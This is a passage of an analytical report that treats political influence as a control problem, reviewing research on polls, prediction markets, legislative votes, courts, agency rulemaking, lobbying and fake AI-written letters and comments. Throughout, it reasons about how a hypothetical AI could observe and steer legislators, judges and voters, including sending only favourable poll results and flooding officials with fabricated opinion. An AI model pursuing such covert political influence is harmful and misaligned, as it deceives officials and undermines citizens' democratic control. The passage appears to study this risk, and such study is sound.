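In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the polls' stated margins of error imply. In a two-candidate race, a 3.5-point error in one candidate's share means a seven-point error in the lead. The result fell within the 95% margin of error for only 73% of Senate polls, compared with 88% of state polls in presidential races.

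Taking more polls removes only part of this error. On average, polls of the same race share a bias of about two points, because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. An AI that relied on polls to keep a candidate at 51% could be keeping the candidate at 49%.

More than 90% of the people election pollsters contact don't respond. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes a "total margin of error" that includes the possible effect of this nonresponse. If one person in ten responds, half of those support a candidate, and the pollster knows nothing about the other nine, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Pollsters narrow this range by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those of the same age, education and past vote who do. The polls are biased when that assumption is wrong.

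Doubling the stated margin is therefore only a rough guide. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) repeats a warning that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large surveys of volunteers, even though the large surveys have smaller stated margins.

### A bias that changes direction

A controller could correct for a constant bias, but the bias in US polls has changed from one election to the next. The table gives the polls' average error in the lead. The figures up to 2024 come from Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*. The provisional figure for 2026 comes from Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), which covers 27 races for governor and the Senate.

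| Election | Party whose position the polls overstated | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Democrats | 3.1 |
| 2018 | Democrats | 0.1 |
| 2020 | Democrats | 4.6 |
| 2022 | Republicans | 0.6 |
| 2024 | Democrats | 2.7 |
| 2026 | Republicans | about 4 |

An AI that had learned from 2024 to subtract 2.7 points from every Democratic lead would have increased the 2026 error from four points to nearly seven.

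The causes of polling errors can be hard to find even afterwards. National polls in 2020 had their largest error in 40 years. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, ruled out late changes of mind, respondents who lied about supporting Donald Trump, and samples with too few less-educated voters. They could not identify the cause because nobody knew how the people who refused to answer had voted. One possibility is that Trump's attacks on "fake" polls led his strongest supporters to stop answering them. If so, a politician can make an opponent's polls less accurate just by telling supporters not to respond.

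Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames the 2026 polling error on pollsters' assumptions about turnout. He argues that pollsters reached a politically representative sample but gave too little weight to people who had rarely voted before, a group that swung heavily to the Democrats. In 25 cases, pollsters published a figure for all registered voters and a more Republican one for likely voters. The likely-voter figures missed the result by 4.4 points on average and the registered-voter figures by 2.6. Morris runs polls himself, and Pew Research Center thinks it is too early to name a cause. But if he is right, the error came from a turnout correction that had usually worked.

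### Detecting a one-point shift

Feedback depends more on changes in support than on its exact level, and a constant bias cancels out when a campaign compares two polls. Clinton and colleagues found that the 2020 polling error was stable throughout the campaign, so the remaining difficulty for a controller is sample size.

Suppose support is near 50% and a campaign wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ between two separate polls, at the usual 5% level of significance. Each poll needs

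n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / δ²

respondents. For a one-point shift, δ is 0.01 and n is about 39,000. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that in some leading polls, adjusting the sample to match the population raises the random error by about 30%, and n then rises to about 66,000. Two polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a shift of more than six points.

The advertising campaign in the earlier example moved support by 0.165 percentage points in a month. Detecting that change would require about 1.4 million respondents in each poll.

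Pooling many small polls avoids the cost but adds delay. At one poll of 1,000 people a day, it takes 39 days to collect enough respondents for each reading, and the average answer is then almost three weeks old. Interviewing the same people twice requires far fewer respondents, about 2,000 if their answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.95. But some will drop out, and supporters of a candidate who is having a bad week may be less willing to answer, which looks like a loss of support.

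The polls also measure the whole electorate much better than its parts. Pasek and colleagues found that polls in 2024 agreed closely on the candidates' overall standing but differed widely on how particular groups would vote, especially Hispanic Americans. Pollsters concentrated on seven swing states and neglected others. An AI trying to steer a small group of voters, or a race that few people follow, would get much less useful feedback from polls.

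### Markets and social media

Prediction markets react much faster. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading before the 2024 election on Kalshi, a US exchange that supplied the data. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, yet their prices gave better forecasts than the leading models based on polls. Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. In the national race, four large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252.

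That evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single election, which Trump won. A constant 58% forecast for Trump would have scored 0.176 without using any data. In 24 House districts where few people traded, Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model, scoring 0.241 against 0.192. Steering is most likely to work in small contests like these, but the market gives its least accurate feedback there.

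Clinton and Huang (2025) are more sceptical in *Prediction Markets?*. Across more than 2,500 markets in 2024, 93% of those on PredictIt predicted better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, so at least one price had to be wrong.

Prediction markets correctly forecast the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterm elections, but they gave the losing candidate for the Senate in South Carolina a 70% chance on election day, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A single miss at 70% proves little, since three in ten such favourites should lose. Kalshi and Polymarket each claimed to have called about 98% of races correctly, but a political researcher pointed out that many of those races were easy to predict, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in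 US election forecasts*.

Market prices also measure a candidate's chance of winning rather than their level of support. Suppose forecasts of a candidate's lead typically miss by four points. If a tied candidate gains one point, the probability of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If a candidate who leads by 12 points loses one, it falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Prices therefore respond clearly to small changes in support in a close race, but are almost useless for noticing early trouble in a safe one.

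Rivals can also distort prediction markets. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold. They placed bets that moved prices up or down by five points in randomly chosen markets and left the others alone. Other traders partly reversed the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate.

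Social media is just as quick but less representative. In 2019, after a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced, social media users overwhelmingly condemned him, while a poll found that more Virginians wanted him to stay in office than to resign. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) uses this case to introduce a survey of members of twelve political communities on Reddit. Members who believed they were in the minority kept quiet 72.1% of the time. In the largest US politics forum, 74.4% of shared links had a liberal slant, but only 58.6% of active members were liberal.

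The bias can go the other way on another site. *Election Polls on Social Media* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) examined polls that Twitter users posted about the 2020 presidential election. The results leaned heavily towards Trump compared with ordinary polls. Some of the votes were probably bought, and the accounts taking part were more likely to be bots before election day than after it. An AI could learn each site's usual bias, but the bots' owners could quickly change it.

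### Votes in public and bargains in private

Legislative voting records are far more exact than polls. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used past votes to place every member of the US Congress on a left-right scale. In recent Congresses, positions on that scale alone correctly classify more than 90% of individual votes. Many of those votes are easy to classify because the parties vote as blocs, and the figure measures how well the scale fits votes already cast.

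A model can predict each member's vote accurately and still forecast a close vote poorly. Suppose a model is right about each of 100 senators 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it predicts that a bill will get exactly the 51 votes it needs. The typical error in the total is about two votes, and the bill has only about a 57% chance of passing. In practice the errors are likely to fall on the wavering members, whose votes decide the result.

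The record also omits everything that never comes to a vote. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and most of the rest die without a vote of the whole chamber. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins showed that leaders of the majority party in the House rarely allow a final vote on a bill that most of their own members oppose. A model trained on recorded votes therefore learns how members choose between the options leaders give them, but little about what leaders will offer or would accept in exchange.

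Party whips' private tallies of how members plan to vote are the closest thing to a direct measurement of a legislature's state, but outsiders seldom see them in time to use them. For *The Whips* (2018), the political scientist C. Lawrence Evans had to collect old tallies from the archives of former leaders. An AI working for a party leader might get the current count every evening, while one outside the party would have to infer it from speeches, past votes and leaks.

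### Years between a filing and a ruling

Court decisions are moderately predictable. The model in Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used only information available before each decision. Across almost two centuries of US Supreme Court cases, it correctly predicted about 70% of the outcomes and 72% of the justices' individual votes. Part of that accuracy takes no skill, because always predicting that the court will reverse the lower court would have been right in about two thirds of cases in recent decades. In an earlier contest to predict decisions from the court's 2002 term, a simple statistical model got 75% of the outcomes right, while legal experts got 59% right.

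A model that is right 70% of the time would help an AI decide which cases to support, but the AI couldn't use it to check whether its support was having any effect, because a court gives almost no sign of its position between the hearing and the ruling. The case that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States took more than four years. A clinic sued over a Mississippi law in March 2018, and the Supreme Court heard the case in December 2021 and ruled in June 2022. A justice had drafted a majority opinion by February 2022, but the public learned of it only in May, when somebody leaked it, which doesn't happen in most cases.

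Agencies can be even slower. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average.

The public can see only part of how federal agencies make rules. Agencies publish a list of planned rules twice a year. They later publish each proposal, usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment, and then publish the final rule with their reasons. Before publishing a proposal, officials may spend years drafting it, consulting other departments and talking to the industries it will affect. By the time the public can read it, the agency has made many of the main choices.

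If deviations grow by 30% a year and the controller's information and actions take four years to have an effect, the smallest typical deviation the controller can achieve is 4.3 times the typical yearly shock, according to the delay formula. Some governments have tried to get information sooner. In the early 1970s, Chile's Cybersyn project collected daily production data from factories.

### People who hide their views

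The silent members on Reddit risk only unpleasant replies, but people who could be imprisoned for speaking out have much stronger reasons to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls such concealment preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person joins. He gives the example of ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

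0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests alone, which puts open opposition at 10%. Nobody else has a threshold of 10 or less, so nobody joins and the regime looks secure. If a small grievance then lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins and opposition reaches 20%. This is enough to bring in the third person, whose protest brings in the fourth, and so on until 90% of the population is in open revolt.

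The day before, anyone watching the streets would have seen one protester out of ten in both cases. In control terms, the state isn't observable from public behaviour, because two very different societies can produce the same behaviour. Monitoring everyone's conduct wouldn't help, since the societies differ in what people would do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. Kuran cites a survey, taken after the revolution, in which only 5% of East Germans said they had expected it a year earlier.

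A list experiment can estimate support for a country's leader without requiring anyone to reveal their opinion of the leader. Each person in one group sees the names of three politicians and reports only how many they support. A second group sees the same names plus the leader's. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the leader's support. In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. So public answers can sometimes be fairly honest even in an autocracy. But list experiments need large samples, because the answers also vary with people's opinions of the other politicians. They also measure present support, whereas Kuran's thresholds concern what people would do if others acted first.

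Officials have reason to mislead a ruler who judges them by their reports. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied China's air pollution figures before and after the government installed automatic monitors that local officials could not easily tamper with. Reported particle levels rose by 35% immediately after the change, which implies that the earlier reports had been about a quarter too low. Martínez (2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of growth in their night-time lights, and estimated that the most autocratic governments overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The pollution study is better evidence about what rulers know, since a government that publishes false growth figures may keep accurate ones for its own use.

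An AI that steered such a country through its officials would get the same distorted reports. It could avoid some of them with satellites and automatic instruments, which measure smoke and light well but can't measure loyalty.

### AI as respondent, saboteur and forecaster

Simulated citizens could also stand in for poll respondents. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested this by having ChatGPT imitate the participants in a large US election survey. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied too little from person to person. The simulated relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong, and the same instructions gave different results a few months later.

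A more basic limitation is that simulated respondents reflect only the data on which the developer trained the model. Researchers can use them to estimate how people might respond to a new event, but not to measure how people did respond. A simulation based on voters' habits in 2024 would probably have missed the infrequent voters who swung to the Democrats in 2026.

AI may also make surveys of real people less reliable. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person with a consistent biography. It passed 99.8% of the checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated respondents. He calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 election, between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

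The numbers are so small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is only 15 people. A larger distortion is not much harder: 79 false responses, costing a few dollars, would turn a tie in that poll into a five-point lead. The threat is greatest for surveys that anyone can join. Surveys that recruit people by post from randomly chosen addresses are much harder to infiltrate, but they are slower and more expensive. If false respondents became common, fast and accurate information about voters might be available mainly to those who could pay for it, or to platforms that observe their users directly.

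AI can also forecast, which would help a controller act before data from its slower sensors arrive. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about future events. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

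If a model matched the best humans on such a test, its score still wouldn't show how often it can foresee the shocks that make delay harmful, because the score is an average over many kinds of question. The model also couldn't correct a bias that all the polls shared unless it had other evidence about who was going to vote.

The table sets out what each sensor can offer a controller.

| Sensor | Error | How often it reports | Delay |
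|---|---|---|---|
| Election polls | Typically 3.5 points in a candidate's share | Daily in major races, rarely in small ones | Days to weeks |
| Prediction markets | Modest in large contests, greater where few people trade | Continuously | Minutes to hours |
| Social media | Links 16 points more liberal than members on Reddit's main US politics forum; pro-Trump bias in Twitter polls | Continuously | Minutes |
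| Recorded votes in Congress | Almost none for the votes themselves; bargaining stays hidden | After each vote | Too late for that vote |
| Models of the US Supreme Court | Wrong in about 30% of cases | About 60 rulings a year | Months from hearing to ruling, often years from filing |
| Published agency rules | None in the text; early drafting stays hidden | Lists of plans twice a year | About four years from start to finish |
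| Local officials' pollution reports in China, before automatic monitors | About a quarter too low | Regularly | Short, but the error lasted for years |

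## Field and statistical studies of influence on legislatures, courts and agencies

An AI that knows how every senator leans still needs a way to change what senators do. Researchers have measured the effects of several methods that outsiders use to influence lawmakers, officials and judges, mostly in the United States. Most of these methods have weak effects, and they work much better for stopping a change than for making one.

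### Whose consent a law needs

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained much of this difference in *Veto Players* (2002). Each veto player accepts only proposals it prefers to the current law, so the law can change only if some proposal satisfies all of them. Adding a veto player can shrink the range of possible changes but never widen it, and the range usually shrinks as the players' views move apart.

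A US federal statute needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of both chambers can override a president's veto, which they rarely do. The Senate passes bills by a simple majority, but ending debate on most of them takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a vote. Some budget bills are exempt. Party leaders and committee chairs can also keep a bill off the agenda, and courts can later strike down a law if someone with a right to sue challenges it.

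Suppose positions on a tax run from 0 to 100, and the current law stands at 50. The House's ideal is 60, so it would accept anything between 50 and 70. The president's ideal is 80, and the middle senator's is 58. But the 60th vote has to come from a senator whose ideal is 52, and who would therefore accept nothing above 54. The tax can rise by at most 4 points, even though the House, the president and the middle senator all want it to rise by at least 8. An AI trying to raise the tax would gain nothing by persuading the president. If it moved that senator's ideal from 52 to 55, the limit would rise from 54 to 60, unless another senator then became the obstacle.

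Blocking a change in the law takes far less influence than making one. Suppose an actor can get its way with each of four bodies (the House, the Senate, the president and the courts) 80% of the time, independently. It needs all four to change the law, which happens 41% of the time, but only one to block a change, which happens 99.8% of the time. The real gap is smaller because one party often controls several of these bodies at once.

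### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, measured how often lobbyists get what they want. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. Studies of lobbying often start from famous fights instead, but those are unusual almost by definition. The 98 issues in the sample ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers' services in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

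Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. Most of the changes that did occur were large, with 27 significant and 13 modest. Lobbyists had usually started long before the study and continued after it. Farm groups, for example, tried in every Congress to open trade with Cuba.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

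The comparison of lobbying budgets covers only 64 issues, so the 52% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way from chance alone. Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the richer side should win at least 60% of the time, but their data can't rule out a true rate of 60%.

They do find an effect in statistical models that compare each side's resources with its opponents'. The table gives the estimated chance that a side gets its way within two years. The first two rows compare a side poorer than its opponents (20th percentile) with a richer one (80th percentile).

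| Situation | Defending current policy | Seeking a change |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer than its opponents | 76% | 17% |
| Richer than its opponents | 94% | 32% |
| The president's administration does not oppose it | 88% | 24% |
| The president's administration opposes it | 29% | 6% |

A poorly funded defender of current policy does much better than a well-funded challenger. The administration's support helps either side more than money does, though this may be partly because presidents choose fights they expect to win. An AI with a large budget would gain more from an ally in the White House than from a bigger lobbying campaign.

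Such an ally can also act without Congress. Drug companies and citizen groups fought over a proposal to let African countries use cheap generic AIDS drugs. Congress dropped it from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. A later president can reverse these victories just as easily. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department restricted the land that mines could use for processing ore, and President Bush's appointees lifted the restriction after 2001.

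The rich can have a large long-run advantage even if each round of lobbying has weak results, because current policy already reflects earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of banks that earned billions from student loans while the government carried the risk. The banks only needed this policy to stay in place, and it did in every Congress up to the time of the study.

### What a donation buys

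Studies that compare donations with votes can't easily separate cause from effect, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, who wanted their representative to support a bill banning a chemical. All the members who wanted to attend had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in a random third of the emails and as constituents in the rest.

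Offices in both groups granted some kind of meeting about half the time, but those that knew about the donations sent more senior people. The representative or chief of staff attended in 12.5% of cases (about 8 of 64 offices) when the office knew, and in 2.4% (about 3 of 127) when it didn't. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain because the counts are so small. The emails didn't say that anyone had given to that particular representative, or how much.

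The experiment did not show that meetings lead to laws. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better access. A records request takes no time from a senior politician, which may explain why this result differs from the one for meetings.

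An early meeting could be more useful to an AI for gathering information than for influencing the outcome. Half an hour with a chief of staff might reveal an objection to a bill weeks before it shows up in a vote.

### Telling legislators what voters think

Legislators are often wrong about what their constituents want, so information can change their votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

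This is one of the few experiments to show that an outsider changed real votes in a legislature, and the method was cheap. If the respondents were spread evenly over the state's 70 House districts, each district had about 150 of them, giving a typical error of about four percentage points. But honest results can only move a legislator towards the constituents' opinion, whatever the sender wants. An AI could send only the results that suited it, but legislators might eventually notice the pattern.

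The information also seems to affect only the legislators who receive it directly. A first reanalysis of the experiment suggested that the information had spread between legislators with similar views, which would have nearly doubled its total effect. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a coding error, so the experiment doesn't support informing a few legislators in the hope of influencing others.

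In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to view accurate figures on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% of offices in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second viewed them, according to the website PoliSciData, and those that did were no more accurate about constituents' opinions afterwards. The New Mexico legislators received results on a question they were about to vote on, which may be why those results had an effect.

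### Letters from voters who don't exist

If legislators act on what they believe voters want, false beliefs about voters might also influence them. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators on six issues, including gun control, schools and taxes. (The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* gives the number of emails as 32,000.) Students wrote half of the emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned from the students' letters, wrote the rest.

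Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that legislators replied to GPT-3's letters and human-written ones at almost the same rate, with a difference of 2% overall and none on three of the six issues. GPT-3 is primitive by current standards, and later models would presumably be harder to detect from style alone. Some legislators told the researchers that they recognise fakes in other ways, either because the letters mention no local places or because the district is so small that they know most of the names.

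An office may answer every letter politely while ignoring the opinion in it, so a reply doesn't show that a letter would change a vote. Nobody has combined the two experiments by sending legislators false evidence of opinion and recording how they voted, and such a test would be hard to justify ethically. Fake letters would also lose their effect with use, because an office that learns half its mail comes from machines will give less weight to all of it. Real constituents would then lose some of their influence, but people who can get a meeting would not.

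### Comments on proposed rules

Outsiders can try to influence a US federal agency by commenting on its proposed rules, and the agency has to respond to the significant points. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on 30 proposed rules with the final rules. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters asked for. The study can't prove that the comments caused the changes, because companies may ask for what they already know an agency will grant. Companies may also offer technical detail that officials need, which a capable AI could supply in large amounts.

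The sheer number of comments has much less effect. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, most of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student used software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

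The commission repealed the rules by three votes to two, along party lines. It had adopted them in 2015, under a Democratic majority, and it restored them in 2024, both times by the same margin. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Millions of comments apparently did not change the commission's decisions, which the appointment of one commissioner could reverse.

A campaign against a regional agency may have had more effect. In June 2025 the board responsible for air quality in the Los Angeles area voted seven to five against rules to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help write comments. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written to it.

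The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way. But businesses and some local governments also opposed the rules, and nobody has established that the comments changed any votes. Even so, the case is more worrying than the net-neutrality one, because a regional board hears from far fewer people and may take 20,000 messages as a real sign of public anger.

AI-written comments could also delay a rule without persuading anyone, which would benefit an actor that wanted to keep current policy. A court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection, so if thousands of distinct technical objections arrived, the agency would have to give some attention to each. Agencies can use AI to sort the objections, but officials remain responsible for the answers.

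### Slow levers on courts

The most powerful way to influence a court is to choose its judges. A Supreme Court appointment needs only the president and a simple majority of the Senate, which makes it easier than passing most laws, and it lasts for life. But vacancies are infrequent. Fifteen new justices joined the court between 1976 and 2022, about one every three years. If vacancies arose at random at that rate, a president would have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting none in a four-year term, as happened to Jimmy Carter.

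An actor that controlled every appointment would have to replace two of the six justices in a six-to-three majority to reverse it, which would take about nine years on average at the same rate. Justices also time their retirements so that a president they like can choose the successor, which would make the wait longer. Lower federal courts offer more opportunities. Presidents Trump and Biden each appointed over 230 judges, out of about 870 posts, in the four-year terms that began in 2017 and 2021.

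Choosing which case to bring is a faster way to influence the Supreme Court. The court agrees to hear only about 60 of the several thousand cases that reach it each year, so an organisation that wants a particular ruling looks for a sympathetic plaintiff with a strong legal claim and often brings several cases at once. AI could make that search much cheaper. The court still decides which cases to take, and winning requires more than the four votes needed to accept a case.

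Litigants can also influence policy by choosing where to sue. In November 2022, opponents of abortion challenged the approval of the drug mifepristone in Amarillo, Texas, where one judge heard almost every case. He suspended the approval nationwide the following April, but the Supreme Court put his order on hold two weeks later. In June 2024 it unanimously dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no right to sue. In June 2025 the Court weakened this tactic by limiting judges' power to block a policy for people who are not part of the case.

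The effect of public opinion on judges is uncertain. The Supreme Court's decisions tend to become more liberal or conservative when the public does, but justices live through the same events as everyone else and might change their views for the same reasons. Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin (2010) concluded that public opinion possibly influences the court, but they were not sure why. In 2022 the court ended the constitutional right to abortion although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

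The evidence is better for judges who have to win elections, as many state judges do. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) examined more than 22,000 sentences in Pennsylvania and found that judges punished serious crimes more harshly as their next election approached. They attributed at least 1,800 extra years of prison to this effect. The methods campaigns use to persuade voters may therefore also influence elected judges' rulings.

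### Opponents and the thermostat

Successful lobbying attracts opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues found that when one side of an issue had more resources, the other side tended to have more too, with a correlation of about 0.4. When a proposal to normalise trade with China gained support, unions and leading House Democrats organised against it, while business groups, the White House and three former presidents organised for it. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues studied. The richer side won six of the seven where it defended current policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted change.

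This limits what an AI could gain from a larger budget, because opponents can respond by spending more. They will do so only if they notice the campaign and think it might succeed, so a quiet change to an obscure rule may meet no opposition.

The public pushes back as well. Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared it to a thermostat, which turns the heating down once a room gets warm. In his model, people have a preferred level of policy P*, and their demand for more of it is

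R = P* − P

where P is the current level. If voters want defence spending of 100 and the government spends 90, they ask for 10 more. If the government then raises it to 110, they ask for 10 less, although their underlying preference hasn't changed. Wlezien found this pattern in US opinion on defence and on social spending. In 1980 more than half of Americans told a regular national survey that the country spent too little on defence. Spending then rose sharply under President Reagan, and by the middle of the decade fewer than one in five said so.

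A recent case looks similar. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after the new Trump administration had sharply restricted immigration. Other things changed that year too, but the 25-point fall is far larger than any effect campaigns had in the field experiments on persuasion.

The thermostat is a feedback loop that works against an actor that keeps pushing policy in one direction. Each success lowers public demand for the next step, unless the actor can also move P*, which is much harder. But the loop is slow, since voters have to notice the change and then wait for an election, and it hardly works on policies that few people hear about, including many that lobbyists work on. An actor that wants to reverse a visible policy can also use the thermostat, and may only have to wait for opinion to turn and then encourage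 the shift.

### Averages and decisive people

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide the few cases where one person decides the outcome. If an AI could find and change the decisive vote on one issue in twenty, it would alter about five outcomes in a sample of 98 issues. Five would be too few to distinguish from chance, but they might matter more than all the others.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups help to predict which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles this with Baumgartner and colleagues' results by arguing that a small top tier can have real influence even when the two sides' total resources cancel out. That is plausible, but Baumgartner and colleagues also counted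 how many of Fortune magazine's 25 most powerful lobbying organisations were on each side, and found that the number made no difference to success. On 17 issues, organisations from that list opposed one another.

The objection does show that weak average effects can't prove an AI harmless. In July 2017 the Senate voted on a bill to repeal parts of President Obama's health-care law, which millions of people relied on for insurance. The bill failed by 49 votes to 51, and if one opponent had switched sides, the vice president could have broken the tie. The best-remembered vote against it came from John McCain, a Republican whom the vice president had spent part of the evening trying to persuade.

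The decisive person was easy to identify that night but hard to influence. By the end, both sides usually know which members are undecided and concentrate on them, so an outsider competes with presidents, party leaders and longtime friends. An AI might do better earlier, when fewer people have identified the member who will matter, but it would then have to forecast who that would be, and the forecast would often be wrong.

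Blocking makes this easier because the blocker can choose which decision-maker to influence. In the tax example, an actor that wanted the increase had to satisfy the 60th senator, whoever that turned out to be. An opponent could try to influence that senator, a committee chair who hadn't scheduled a hearing, or later a judge. If one refused, it could try another.

Blocking legislation can also have large effects over time, because conditions change while the law stays the same. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Prices have risen by about half since then, so the wage has lost about a third of its purchasing power, though Congress never voted to cut it. An actor that benefits from a new technology could gain in the same way by blocking any law on it, since the technology would keep spreading under rules written before it existed.

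But some policies need regular renewal, and blocking the renewal causes disruption instead of stability. In autumn 2025 the Senate failed for weeks to find 60 votes for a spending bill, and much of the federal government closed for 43 days. That outcome would suit an actor that wanted only disruption, but one that wanted to protect existing policy would have to help get every veto player to consent to the renewal.

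## Historical cases of steering by feedback

Most of the studies so far examine one sensor or one lever at a time. Governments and intelligence agencies have had to use sensors and levers together against real opponents, and some left good records. Central banks have steered inflation by feedback for decades. In the early 1970s, Chile's government built Project Cybersyn, a network for managing nationalised industry with daily data. After a coup attempt failed in Iran in 1953, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) improvised another within days. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary for 16 years with control of almost every political lever.

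| | Central banks | Cybersyn | Iran, August 1953 | Hungary, 2010–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep inflation near a target | Raise industrial output | Replace the prime minister | Stay in power |
| What the steerer observed | Prices and jobs, monthly | About five figures per factory, daily | Crowds and troops in Tehran, as events unfolded | Opinion, by constant polling |
| Main levers | Short-term interest rate | Managers, materials, transport | Royal decrees, publicity, crowds, soldiers | Laws, courts, media, electoral rules, public money |
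| Delay | A year or more | Several days for the data | Hours to days | Days for a retreat, years for a new institution |
| Opponents | Governments that want lower rates | Truck owners, opposition parties, the US government | The prime minister's troops, the communist party | Opposition parties, the European Union, a defector |
| Result | Usually close to target, with two large failures | Helped the government survive a strike, but not a coup | Failure, then success three days later | Three re-elections, then a landslide defeat |

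### Central banks

The US Federal Reserve has a legal duty to pursue stable prices and high employment, and since 2012 it has aimed for 2% inflation. It gets new figures every month and reviews its interest rate eight times a year. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows price rises, but only after a long delay. The Bank of England has estimated that a change in its rate has its full effect on output after about a year and on inflation after about two years.

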